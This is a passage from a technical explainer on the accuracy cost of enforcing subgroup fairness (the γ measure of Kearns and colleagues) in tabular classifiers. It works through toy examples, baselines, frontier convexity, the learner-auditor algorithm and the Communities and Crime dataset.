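# The accuracy cost of removing subgroup unfairness: error-unfairness frontiers on tabular data

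## What subgroup unfairness is and how its accuracy cost is measured

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative. In tabular data, each case is a row in a table, with a column for each feature, such as age, income or years of schooling. Lenders use such classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and courts use them to predict who will reoffend. Developers train a classifier on rows whose true labels they know, and judge it first by its error, the share of rows it labels wrongly.

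A classifier with a low overall error rate can still make more mistakes on some groups than on others. Research on algorithmic fairness therefore compares mistakes across groups that differ in a protected attribute, a feature such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. One common measure is the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier labels positive. If "positive" means "will reoffend", a false positive is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, and a group with a high false positive rate has good reason to object.

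A classifier can pass every comparison between men and women, and between each race and the others, yet still treat some combination, such as black women, much worse than everybody else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this failure "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and proposed a stronger requirement that rates be nearly equal across every subgroup in a very large class at once. Adding a constraint can never lower the best achievable error and may well raise it, so whether this requirement is practical has to be tested empirically. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) measured its effect on accuracy on four datasets in a companion paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. Their unit of unfairness is unintuitive at first, and parts of any error-unfairness curve can be worked out by arithmetic before training a model.

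### Blue men and green women

The standard illustration has two protected attributes, race (blue or green) and gender (man or woman). Suppose there are 800 people, 200 in each of the four combinations, and half of each group has a truly negative label. The classifier labels all blue men and green women positive and everyone else negative, ignoring any other information about them.

| Group | Truly negative | Of these, labelled positive | False positive rate |
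|---|---|---|---|
| Blue men | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Green women | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Blue women | 100 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Green men | 100 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All men | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All women | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All blue people | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All green people | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |

An auditor who checks one attribute at a time finds a false positive rate of exactly 0.5 for each value of that attribute, even though the classifier misclassifies every blue man with a negative label and no blue woman with one.

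### The definition of γ

To put a number on this, Kearns and colleagues describe a subgroup by a rule $g$ over the protected attributes $x$, with $g(x)=1$ for the people who belong to it. For a classifier $D$ and true label $y$, two quantities matter:

$$\alpha(g) = \Pr[g(x)=1,\ y=0], \qquad \beta(g,D) = |FP(D) - FP(D,g)|.$$

Here $\alpha(g)$ is the share of all people who are both in subgroup $g$ and truly negative. $FP(D)$ is the overall false positive rate of the classifier $D$, $FP(D,g)$ is its rate inside the subgroup, and $\beta(g,D)$ is the gap between the two. The classifier is $\gamma$-fair with respect to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of subgroups if $\alpha(g)\cdot\beta(g,D) \le \gamma$ for every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$. Its unfairness is the smallest such $\gamma$, which is the largest value of $\alpha(g)\cdot\beta(g,D)$ over all subgroups in $\mathcal{G}$.

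Truly negative blue men make up 100 of the 800 people, so their mass is 1/8. Their rate is 1.0 against 0.5 overall, a gap of 1/2. The product is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, or 0.0625, and the other three combinations have the same product.

Marginal fairness and subgroup fairness use the same formula and differ only in $\mathcal{G}$, the class of groups. For marginal fairness, the class contains only groups that share a value of a single protected attribute: all men, all women, all blue people and all green people. The toy classifier has a marginal unfairness of zero. For subgroup fairness, the class is large and might contain a group for every combination of values, of which there are $2^d$ for $d$ yes-or-no attributes. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues define groups with linear threshold rules. Each rule computes a weighted sum of the protected attributes, and the group is everyone whose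 sum passes a cut-off. On one of their datasets, the rules use 18 attributes.

The class of subgroups cannot include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier would then be maximally unfair to the set of people it misclassified, even if that set is not a recognizable social group. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the class to have limited richness (bounded VC dimension), so that a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for all its subgroups at once.

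The unfairness score depends on which subgroups the class contains. If the class also included the subgroup "blue men together with green women", which has mass 1/4 and the same gap of 1/2, the toy classifier's unfairness would double to 1/8. No linear threshold rule over the two attributes can pick out that subgroup, so the score stays at 1/16 if the class contains only subgroups defined by such rules.

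*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite example, in which a whole group scores twice as high as any of its parts. It divides 40 people into four combinations of attribute values, with ten people in each, and compares rates of positive predictions, so a group's mass is its share of everyone. The two combinations with one value of attribute *a* have a rate of 0.9, the other two have a rate of 0.1, and the overall rate is 0.5. Each combination has a mass of 0.25 and differs from the overall rate by 0.4, so it scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The whole group with that value of *a* also differs by 0.4, a gap that Kim and colleagues consider hard to defend in public, but its mass is 0.5, so it scores 0.2.

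This seems to conflict with a remark in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) that fairness across all intersections guarantees fairness for each single attribute. The remark holds for exact fairness, because if every intersection has the overall rate, so does any union of them. But if some deviation is allowed, deviations in the same direction add up when intersections are combined, so a class that lists only the finest intersections can miss a large gap between men and women. Linear threshold rules avoid this problem when the attributes are yes-or-no columns, because a rule with weight on only one column can select all men.

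### How to read a γ of 0.026

A γ of 0.026 looks negligible. It is the starting value on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities in which the task is to predict high violent crime, and it is far from negligible. Kearns and colleagues translate it as a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a subgroup of mass 0.10, since 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.026. The same value fits other pairs just as well:

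| Mass of the worst subgroup | Gap if γ = 0.026 | Gap if γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.2 points | 1 point |
| 0.25 | 10.4 points | 2 points |
| 0.10 | 26 points | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 52 points | 10 points |

They refer somewhat loosely to a subgroup comprising 10% of the population, but its mass includes only its truly negative members. About 70% of the communities in this dataset are truly negative. A subgroup with 10% of all communities and the same mix of labels would therefore have a mass of 0.07, so a γ of 0.026 would mean a gap of 37 percentage points.

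The product can never exceed $p_0/4$, where $p_0$ is the share of all people who are truly negative. Let $s$ be the subgroup's share of those people. The overall rate is an average over the subgroup and everybody else, so the subgroup's gap to it equals $(1-s)$ times the difference between their rates. The product is therefore $p_0\, s(1-s)$ times that difference. Its maximum is 0.125 in the toy example and about 0.175 on Communities and Crime, where 0.026 is roughly a seventh of the maximum. The same expression shows that a subgroup and its complement always get the same score, so an audit that names "blue men" and one that names "everybody except blue men" have found the same thing.

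Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size, rather than reporting the largest gap, because a rate measured on a handful of people is mostly noise. They could have set a minimum group size and a maximum gap separately, but they chose to control both with one parameter, γ. Kim and colleagues still weighted by group size in 2025. The main objection to the measure is that a small subgroup can have a very large gap even when γ is low.

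### "Equal opportunity" has two meanings

Both papers by Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates across groups. The term comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), where it means equal true positive rates, with the positive label as the advantaged outcome. In that paper's example, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro use "equalized odds" to mean that both true and false positive rates are equal across groups.

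The two usages agree if the negative label is the good one, as it is on Communities and Crime. A false positive there is a peaceful community that the classifier marks as violent, so equal false positive rates give peaceful communities the same chance of being recognized as such. With the labels swapped, this is Hardt's condition. On two of the other datasets in the study, the positive label is the good one, since the classifier predicts who will pass the bar exam and who earns at least $50,000. A false positive on the bar exam dataset is a person who fails but was predicted to pass, and equalizing the rate of that mistake does not constrain how the classifier treats people who would have passed.

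*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, uses a less confusing name for equal false positive rates, "predictive equality". But the association with Hardt's term persists. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), for example, presents the Kearns definition as motivated by equality of opportunity.

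### The frontier

We can plot each classifier as a point by its error and its γ. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The classifiers that no other classifier dominates form the frontier. The accuracy cost of reaching a given γ is the error on the frontier at that γ minus the error of the unconstrained classifier, which a developer who ignored fairness would choose.

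The term "frontier" is used for two different curves. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), by Menon and Williamson, defines it as the best trade-off any classifier could achieve, and stresses that this trade-off depends on the problem rather than the technique. Experimenters can plot only the second curve, which shows the best pairs of error and unfairness that a particular method found. Because those pairs are achievable, the true cost is at most what the plot shows, and may be less.

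### The constant classifier sets a ceiling

A classifier that gives everyone the same label has the same false positive rate in every subgroup, zero if the label is negative and one if it is positive. Its γ is therefore zero, whatever the class of subgroups. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds is easy to satisfy in this way, and Kearns and colleagues use the same fact to guarantee that their optimization problem always has a solution.

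The better of the two constant classifiers always predicts the more common label, and its error is the baseline error. The cost of exact fairness therefore can't exceed the baseline error minus the unconstrained error. On Communities and Crime, the baseline error is 0.30 and the unconstrained linear classifier's error is about 0.12, so the cost is at most about 18 percentage points. In the toy example the cap is zero, because the labels are unrelated to race or gender and both the gerrymandered classifier and a constant one are wrong half the time.

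The cap depends on how balanced the labels are. If 90% of people share a label, the baseline error is 0.10, and no fairness constraint of this kind can raise the error by more than 10 points. Two of the four datasets in the study, Law School and Adult, were originally very unbalanced. Kearns and colleagues discarded rows at random until the labels were roughly even, because errors are hard to compare otherwise. That put the baselines at 0.49 and 0.50 (Student, the fourth dataset, has 0.47) and made a much larger accuracy cost possible. An accuracy cost measured in points on a balanced sample does not carry over to the full data.

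Nobody would deploy a constant classifier, of course. It is useful as a reminder that a γ of zero is no achievement by itself.

### The random-mixture line

Choosing at random between the unconstrained classifier and the constant one gives a range of compromises without further training. For each person, this method uses the constant classifier with probability $q$ and the unconstrained one otherwise. The result is a randomized classifier, a probability distribution over classifiers from which one is drawn for each prediction.

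Its error is the weighted average of the two errors. The false positive rate of every subgroup moves toward the same constant, so every gap shrinks by the factor $1-q$ while the masses stay put, and γ shrinks by that factor too. As $q$ runs from 0 to 1 the mixture traces a straight line. Writing $e_0$ and $\gamma_0$ for the unconstrained error and unfairness and $b$ for the baseline error, the line is

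$$e(\gamma) = e_0 + (b - e_0)\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_0}\right).$$

On Communities and Crime, replacing half of the predictions at random with "low crime" gives an error of 0.21 and a γ of 0.013. Replacing more of them raises the error by about 0.7 percentage points for each 0.001 reduction in γ. A method that brings γ down to 0.005 therefore needs an error below 0.265 to beat random replacement.

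Published bias mitigation methods have often failed to beat even a simple baseline. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen et al., 2022) compared 17 methods with Fairea, a benchmark that overwrites a random 10% to 100% of a model's predictions, in steps of 10%, with the majority label. The study covered up to eight tasks and seven kinds of model, with 50 runs each, and protected one attribute at a time. The best method, which only reweights the training examples, beat the benchmark in 77% of cases, and the worst beat it in 13%.

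Few researchers compared bias mitigation methods with random or constant baselines. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found random baselines in 13 of 308 experiments and a constant classifier as a benchmark in four publications. Most of the experiments (254) used the original model as a baseline, and a method can look good in that comparison simply by making its predictions worse for everyone.

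The argument works only if constant classifiers count as fair under the chosen measure. Chen et al. could not build the benchmark for gaps in overall error rate, because a classifier that labels everyone negative is wrong more often about groups with a higher share of positives. Constant classifiers do count as fair under γ.

### Why the ideal frontier is convex

Mixing works for any two classifiers, and this fixes the general shape of the frontier. Let $E(\gamma)$ be the lowest error that a randomized classifier can reach with unfairness at most γ. Take the best classifier at $\gamma_1$ and the best at $\gamma_2$, and use the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The error of the mixture is the average of the two errors with weights $p$ and $1-p$. Each subgroup's gap, counted with its sign, is the same weighted average of its two gaps, so its size cannot exceed the average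 of their sizes. It follows that the mixture has an unfairness of at most $p\gamma_1 + (1-p)\gamma_2$, and hence

$$E(p\gamma_1 + (1-p)\gamma_2) \le p\,E(\gamma_1) + (1-p)\,E(\gamma_2).$$

That is the definition of a convex function. The curve never rises above the straight line between two of its own points.

The same conclusion follows from linear programming, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Kearns and colleagues observe that linear classifiers can label the rows of a fixed dataset in only finitely many ways. A randomized classifier is then a list of weights on those labellings. Its error is linear in the weights, and each subgroup adds two linear constraints, one for a gap in each direction. γ appears only as the bound on the right-hand side of the constraints, and the minimum of a linear program is always convex in that bound, so the minimum error is convex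 in γ. Menon and Williamson had proved an analogous result for a single protected attribute in 2017, and Zeng and colleagues proved it again for a wider family of measures.

The proof relies on randomization. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), by Agarwal and colleagues, allows randomized classifiers because they can achieve better trade-offs than single classifiers. A curve through single classifiers may have non-convex sections that random mixtures of those classifiers would fill in.

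Convexity means that the first reductions in unfairness add the least error and the last ones add the most. *The cost of fairness in classification* helps explain why some frontiers bend sharply and others hardly bend. Changing the predicted label from positive to negative for a person with a 55% chance of being truly positive adds only 0.10 to the expected number of errors, because the original label was nearly a guess. For a person at 95%, the change adds 0.90. In a dataset with many borderline people, the first changes add little error and later ones add more, so the frontier curves. If the features determine every label, each change adds the same error, and in Menon and Williamson's example of this kind the frontier is a straight line wherever there is a trade-off.

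Convexity also provides a check on experiments. If a measured curve bulges above the line between two of its points, mixing the models at those points would give a better result without further training, so the bulge reflects imperfect optimization rather than the data. A smooth convex curve can still lie well above the ideal one, so passing this check does not show that the optimization succeeded.

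Kearns and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, the measured error-unfairness curve runs well below the straight line between its endpoints for much of its length. But a handful of models trained only for marginal fairness did slightly better, on error and subgroup unfairness together, than any model on the curve of the method that targets subgroup unfairness directly. This could not happen with exact optimization, and they attribute it to the fast regression heuristics that both methods use instead.

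A direct estimate of the ideal frontier would show how far such heuristics fall short of it. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) produce one for a simpler problem, with two groups and a requirement of either equal rates of positive predictions or equal true positive rates. They need only each person's group and a soft label, the probability that the true label is positive. The best classifier at any point on the frontier sets a separate cut-off on that probability for each group, so they can vary the cut-offs and calculate error and unfairness without training a fair model. On Adult, with soft labels from an ordinary logistic regression, their curve lay below those of all the fairness methods they compared. Their method does not yet handle γ over a large class of subgroups.

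## The two learning algorithms compared on the same curves

The marginal algorithm and the subgroup algorithm work in mostly the same way. Both return a randomized classifier and enforce fairness by changing the penalties for particular mistakes, then passing the data with its new penalties to an ordinary learning method. But to keep track of groups, the marginal algorithm stores a number for every constraint, while the subgroup algorithm searches for the worst group again in each round.

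### One multiplier per constraint

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* introduced the marginal algorithm for any fairness requirement that consists of linear inequalities on conditional rates. For false positive rates, each group $a$ contributes two of them:

$$FP(Q,a) - FP(Q) \le \varepsilon, \qquad FP(Q) - FP(Q,a) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $Q$ is a randomized classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap. Like the γ constraints in the previous section, both inequalities are linear in the weights that $Q$ puts on its classifiers. Demographic parity and equalized odds also have this form, but calibration does not because it conditions on the classifier's own output.

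Next, the method folds the constraints into the objective. Let $v_k(Q)$ be the amount by which $Q$ violates inequality $k$, negative if there is room to spare. Each inequality gets a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and the sum of error and penalties is the Lagrangian:

$$L(Q,\lambda) = err(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, v_k(Q), \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k \le B.$$

We can treat this as a game in which one player chooses $Q$ to make $L$ small and the other chooses the multipliers to make it large. At equilibrium neither player can gain by switching, and if the bound $B$ is large enough, $Q$ is then the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints. The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds:

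1. Start with a running score $\theta_k = 0$ for every inequality.
2. Set each multiplier to $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k} / (1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j})$.
3. Train the classifier $h_t$ that minimizes $L$ for these multipliers.
4. Add $\eta\, v_k(h_t)$ to each $\theta_k$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Violated inequalities gain weight and slack ones lose it.
5. Stop if the average classifier and the average multipliers are within a tolerance $\nu$ of equilibrium. Otherwise return to step 2.

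The multiplier update is called exponentiated gradient because the multipliers depend on the exponentials of the running scores. The algorithm outputs a randomized classifier that picks one of $h_1, \dots, h_t$ with equal probability.

Step 3 is a cost-sensitive classification problem. A truly positive person has the usual costs, 1 for a negative label and 0 for a positive one. For a truly negative person $i$, a negative label costs 0 and a positive label costs

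$$1 + \sum_{a \ni i} \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_a \frac{\lambda_a}{p_0},$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the multiplier for "rate too high" minus the one for "rate too low", $p_a$ is the share of all people who are in group $a$ and truly negative, and $p_0$ is the share who are truly negative. If the rate for men is too high, a false positive costs more for men and less for women. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can solve this problem. It treats the cheaper label as the true one and uses the difference between the two costs as the weight.

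### Too many subgroups to list

Kearns and colleagues ran this algorithm with groups defined by one attribute at a time. The algorithm needs discrete groups, so they split each continuous attribute at its mean. On Communities and Crime, splitting 18 attributes this way gives 36 groups and 72 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily.

Linear threshold rules over the same 18 attributes can divide the 1,994 communities in more than $10^{40}$ ways. Steps 2 and 4 update every multiplier in every round, and no computer can store $10^{40}$ of them. The bound on the number of rounds grows much more slowly. *A Reductions Approach* gives it as $4\rho^2B^2\log(K+1)/\nu^2$, where $K$ is the number of inequalities and $\rho$ is the largest violation that any single classifier can produce. Going from 72 inequalities to $10^{40}$ raises the logarithm only about twentyfold.

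### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues keep the game but change how the second player moves. Their learner chooses classifiers, and their auditor chooses subgroups. The auditor puts its entire weight $C$ on the subgroup with the largest violation instead of gradually adjusting a long list of multipliers. If no subgroup's violation exceeds γ, it plays zero. This requires a way to find the worst subgroup, but not a list of all the others.

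The problem is the linear program from the previous section, which minimizes the error of a randomized classifier $D$ subject to $\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,D) \le \gamma$ for every subgroup $g$. Each subgroup has two multipliers, $\lambda_g^-$ for a false positive rate above the overall one and $\lambda_g^+$ for a rate below it. For given multipliers, the learner faces a cost-sensitive problem over the $n$ people in the data. A negative label costs zero for everybody. A positive label costs $-1/n$ for a truly positive person, and for a truly negative person $i$ it costs

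$$c_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} (\lambda_g^+ - \lambda_g^-)\big(\Pr[g(x)=1 \mid y=0] - \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=1]\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cost of a mistake. For the second, suppose one subgroup has too high a false-positive rate and contains a share $s$ of the truly negative people. Its members' costs rise by $\lambda_g^-(1-s)/n$ and everyone else's fall by $\lambda_g^- s/n$. The learner can therefore close the gap by making fewer false positives inside the subgroup or more outside it. If the multiplier is large enough, $c_i$ becomes negative for people outside the subgroup, and the learner lowers its total cost by mislabelling them. The marginal algorithm's costs have the same property.

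The auditor's search is a second cost-sensitive problem, in which "label 1" means "put this person in the subgroup". Truly positive people cost nothing either way. To look for a subgroup whose rate is too high, the auditor assigns each truly negative person the cost

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\big(FP(D) - D(X_i)\big),$$

where $D(X_i)$ is the probability that the learner's randomized classifier labels person $i$ positive. The costs within a subgroup add up to $-\alpha(g)\,(FP(D,g) - FP(D))$, so the lowest total cost belongs to the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap. A second search with the signs reversed covers rates that are too low, and the auditor keeps the worse of the two results.

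### One round with eight people

Suppose eight people each have a race, a gender and a score, where the score is an unprotected feature. The learner may use linear threshold rules over all three, and the auditor may use only race and gender. The allowed unfairness is $\gamma = 0.01$ and the auditor's weight is $C = 10$. All costs in the table are in eighths.

| Person | Group | Score | True label | Auditor's cost of including | Cost of a positive label, before | Cost of a positive label, after |
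|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Blue men | High | Positive | 0 | −1 each | −1 each |
| 3 | Blue man | High | Negative | −0.5 | 1 | 4.75 |
| 4, 5 | Green women | High | Positive | 0 | −1 each | −1 each |
| 6 | Green woman | High | Negative | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 7 | Blue woman | Low | Negative | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Green man | Low | Negative | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

With no penalties yet, the learner labels everyone who has a high score as positive. It misclassifies persons 3 and 6, for an error of 0.25. It cannot do better, because each of them has the same features as two truly positive people. The false positive rate is 2/4 overall and 1/2 for men, women, blue people and green people, so the marginal algorithm has nothing to correct and would return this classifier.

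The auditor would get the lowest total cost from a subgroup that includes persons 3 and 6 but not 7 or 8, but no threshold rule over race and gender selects blue men and green women together. The lowest total the auditor can reach is −0.5/8, or −0.0625, which blue men alone give, tied with other subgroups. An unfairness of 0.0625 exceeds 0.01, so the auditor puts a weight of 10 on blue men.

The auditor has played 0 and 10 so far, so in the next round the learner responds to the average, a multiplier of 5. Blue men are a quarter of the truly negative people, so the cost of labelling person 3 positive is $1 + 5 \times 0.75 = 4.75$ eighths, and for each of persons 6, 7 and 8 it is $1 - 5 \times 0.25 = -0.25$. Labelling all three blue men positive would add 2.75 eighths, so the learner labels them negative. It labels everyone else positive, including the two people with low scores, and gets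 five of the eight wrong.

This overshoots badly. The randomized classifier that draws equally from the starting classifier, its repeat in round one and the new one has an error of 0.375 and an unfairness of 0.052, with green women now the worst-treated subgroup. Randomly replacing predictions with a constant label would reach the same unfairness at an error of 0.29. The auditor then penalizes false positives among green women, and the two players swing back and forth until the averages settle. Kearns and colleagues saw similar swings on real data, where the group with the higher false positive rate switched from mostly white to mostly black communities and back within the first 13 rounds.

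### Finding the worst subgroup is as hard as learning

The subgroup algorithm depends on the auditor's search, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner must find a rule that predicts labels better than a coin toss whenever the class contains such a rule, with no assumption about where the labels come from. In an audit, the labels are the classifier's decisions about truly negative people, and the rule must predict them from protected attributes alone. In the table, the rule "blue man" correctly predicts the decision for three of the four truly negative people. If protected attributes can be used to predict a classifier's decisions, some subgroup is treated differently, and the converse also holds. The proof loses at most about a factor of two in the size of the violation.

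Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit subgroups defined by conjunctions of attributes or by linear threshold rules. Such distributions can be contrived, but *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) showed that for general linear threshold rules, even detecting whether an unfair subgroup exists is hard on Gaussian data. The paper also gave an approximation algorithm for rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) limited what any such algorithm can achieve. If a noisy-equations problem that underlies much modern cryptography is as hard as researchers believe,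 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find even a fixed polynomial fraction of the worst violation, or to come within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of it, where $d$ is the number of attributes and $c$ is any positive constant.

These theorems describe what happens as the number of attributes grows. They don't rule out a good audit of 1,994 rows with 18 attributes, or exact methods that are slow in the worst case. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses such a method, with a general-purpose solver whose running time can grow exponentially. Hsu and colleagues warn that if such a solver finds no unfair subgroup, this is not quite a proof that none exists, because commercial solvers get some of their speed from numerical shortcuts and pruning rules that can miss solutions.

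### Two ways to play, with different guarantees

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for the hypothetical case where both players have perfect oracles, meaning subroutines that always solve their cost-sensitive problems exactly.

In the first algorithm, the learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, a no-regret method, which means its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In each round the learner adds up all past losses, adds random noise, and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The auditor responds with the worst subgroup. This reverses the roles in the marginal algorithm, where the multipliers adjust gradually and the learner gives the best response. The reversal works because the learner's total loss is linear in $n$ labels, one per person, however many subgroups there are.

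With high probability, the resulting classifier has an error within $\nu$ of the best possible and exceeds the allowed unfairness by at most a small multiple of $\nu$. The running time is a large polynomial. The analysis sets the number of rounds at $4\sqrt{n}\,\ln(2/\delta)/\nu^4$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With $n = 1{,}994$ communities, $\nu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 66 billion rounds. Each round also needs many calls to the learner's oracle, because the algorithm can only sample from the distribution over classifiers that the noise defines. The bound may be very pessimistic, but Kearns and colleagues did not run this version and left it for future work.

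The published curves come from the second algorithm, which uses fictitious play. In each round, each player gives the best response to the average of the opponent's past plays, as in the example with eight people. A round takes one learner's response and one audit, and involves no randomness, which makes experiments easier to repeat. Its guarantee is much weaker than the first algorithm's, though. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, but the known general bound on its speed worsens with the number of actions and is useless for a game with $10^{40}$ subgroups.

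In 2018 Kearns and colleagues wrote that researchers conjectured fast convergence for fictitious play under fairly general conditions. Samuel Karlin made that conjecture in 1959, proposing that the distance from equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of it in 2014, but their counterexample needed an adversary to choose among tied best responses. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample without an adversary, using a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the distance shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels the progress made in another.

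Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, went further and proved that there is no universal polynomial rate. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the distance shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first move. They verified the construction in the proof-checking language Lean. Halving the distance takes four times as many rounds at the conjectured rate, but 256 times as many in their game with 76 actions per player.

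These games are purpose-built, and there is no evidence that fairness games resemble them. But the conjecture no longer gives us reason to expect fast convergence, so the case for fictitious play here depends on how it behaves on data. The results are mixed. The curves settled within thousands of rounds on some of the four datasets, but on Adult they were still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds.

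### Linear regression in place of perfect oracles

Perfect oracles do not exist for these problems, so Kearns and colleagues used linear regression instead. The learner fits one regression to the costs of a negative label and another to the costs of a positive label, then gives each person the label with the lower predicted cost. A negative label always costs zero, so the learner labels a person positive if the second regression predicts a negative cost. This is a linear threshold rule over all the features. The auditor does the same with only the protected attributes, using people whose true label is negative.

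Regression is fast, but it minimizes squared errors in predicted costs rather than the total cost. In the eight-person example, the learner's first classifier gives the four truly negative people the labels 1 (blue man), 1 (green woman), 0 (blue woman) and 0 (green man). Neither being blue nor being a man changes the average label, so the best linear fit is flat at 0.5. The regression therefore predicts a cost of zero for everybody, and the auditor has no basis for choosing a subgroup, although the unfairness for blue men is 0.0625. Regression would fail in the same way on the standard 800-person illustration used to motivate subgroup fairness. Real data are rarely this symmetrical, and a slight imbalance is enough to lead the regression to select some subgroup, but not necessarily the worst one.

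Hsu and colleagues note that this heuristic has no theoretical guarantee. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the unfairness it detects is only a lower bound on the true unfairness, so a model may look fairer than it is. To check the heuristic, they ran a brute-force audit on Communities and Crime with two protected attributes, trying weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This kind of search would not be feasible with 18 attributes.

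The other approximation is the auditor's weight $C$, which they set to 10 in all experiments. In theory, a finite $C$ lets the final unfairness exceed the allowed γ by up to $(1+2\nu)/C$, which is at least 0.1 here. The unconstrained classifier on Communities and Crime has an unfairness of only 0.026, so the guarantee would hold even if the algorithm did not reduce unfairness at all.

The slope of the ideal frontier is a more useful guide for judging $C$. γ enters the Lagrangian only through the term $-\gamma$ times the auditor's total weight, so the total weight at equilibrium equals the rate at which error rises as γ falls. For the eight people, the lowest achievable error is $0.5 - 4\gamma$, so a total weight of 4 is enough. A cap of 10 can enforce a reduction in γ as long as error rises by no more than one percentage point for each 0.001. Where the frontier is steeper than that, most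 likely close to zero unfairness, the learner does better to accept the penalty and stay unfair. Along the random-mixture line on Communities and Crime, error rises by about 0.7 points for each 0.001. Kearns and colleagues report that larger values of $C$ did not change their findings qualitatively.

Both algorithms are now available in public toolkits. algowatchPenn's *GerryFair*, the code release for the subgroup algorithm, can equalize either false positive or false negative rates. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes GerryFair. An AIF360 demonstration notebook sets $C$ to 100 and also offers decision trees, kernel regression and support vector regression as learners. It runs 500 rounds, which is about a tenth of what convergence took in the experiments, according to the notebook. The default in AIF360 is ten rounds. Anyone who keeps that default will probably get a classifier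 from the early swings, when the mixture can be worse than random replacement. The documentation may not help much. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) searched the toolkit's online documentation and found no description of the method's overall approach.

### How the published frontiers are assembled

Kearns and colleagues run the subgroup algorithm many times, with allowed values of γ from 0 to about 0.03. After every round, they record the error of the current randomized classifier and the unfairness that the auditor finds in it. The undominated pairs from all the runs form the frontier.

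The marginal algorithm's models appear on the same axes, error and subgroup unfairness. Training constrains only their marginal unfairness, and the subgroup auditor measures their subgroup unfairness afterward. Both algorithms use linear threshold classifiers and the same regression heuristic, so differences between their curves should come mainly from their fairness constraints.

Pooling every round means that the algorithm does not need to converge. A run that does not converge still produces thousands of different classifiers, and some of them may be good compromises between error and unfairness. Kearns and colleagues describe the algorithm in such cases as a search tool. Pooling also means that the allowed γ only steers the search, so a point on the frontier may come from a run whose target γ was quite different from that point's unfairness.

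But the selection also biases the result, because the frontier keeps the lowest unfairness values among many thousands, and each value is a lower bound from an imperfect auditor. The frontier will therefore tend to favour rounds in which the auditor missed the worst subgroup. An independent audit of the selected models, with a stronger search than the one used in training, would show how large this effect is. The errors and rates also come from the training data, so the curves show how well each method fits a dataset, not how it would treat new people.

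## Communities and Crime: four points of error for most of the unfairness, nine for all of it

Communities and Crime was the first real dataset Kearns and colleagues ran the subgroup algorithm on, and it produced perhaps the smoothest and most convex of their four frontiers. They chose it mainly for its many continuous protected attributes, which define a very large class of subgroups. Unlike in the other three datasets, each row is a place rather than a person, which changes what a false positive means.

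### Rows that are places

Each of the 1,994 rows describes one US community, using data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the dataset's creators wanted a software tool to support police work, and the police departments of Camden and Philadelphia helped them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) lists 122 predictive columns, five other columns such as place names, and the violent crime rate. That total of 128 is probably why Kearns and colleagues report 128 features in their companion study but 122 in their first paper.

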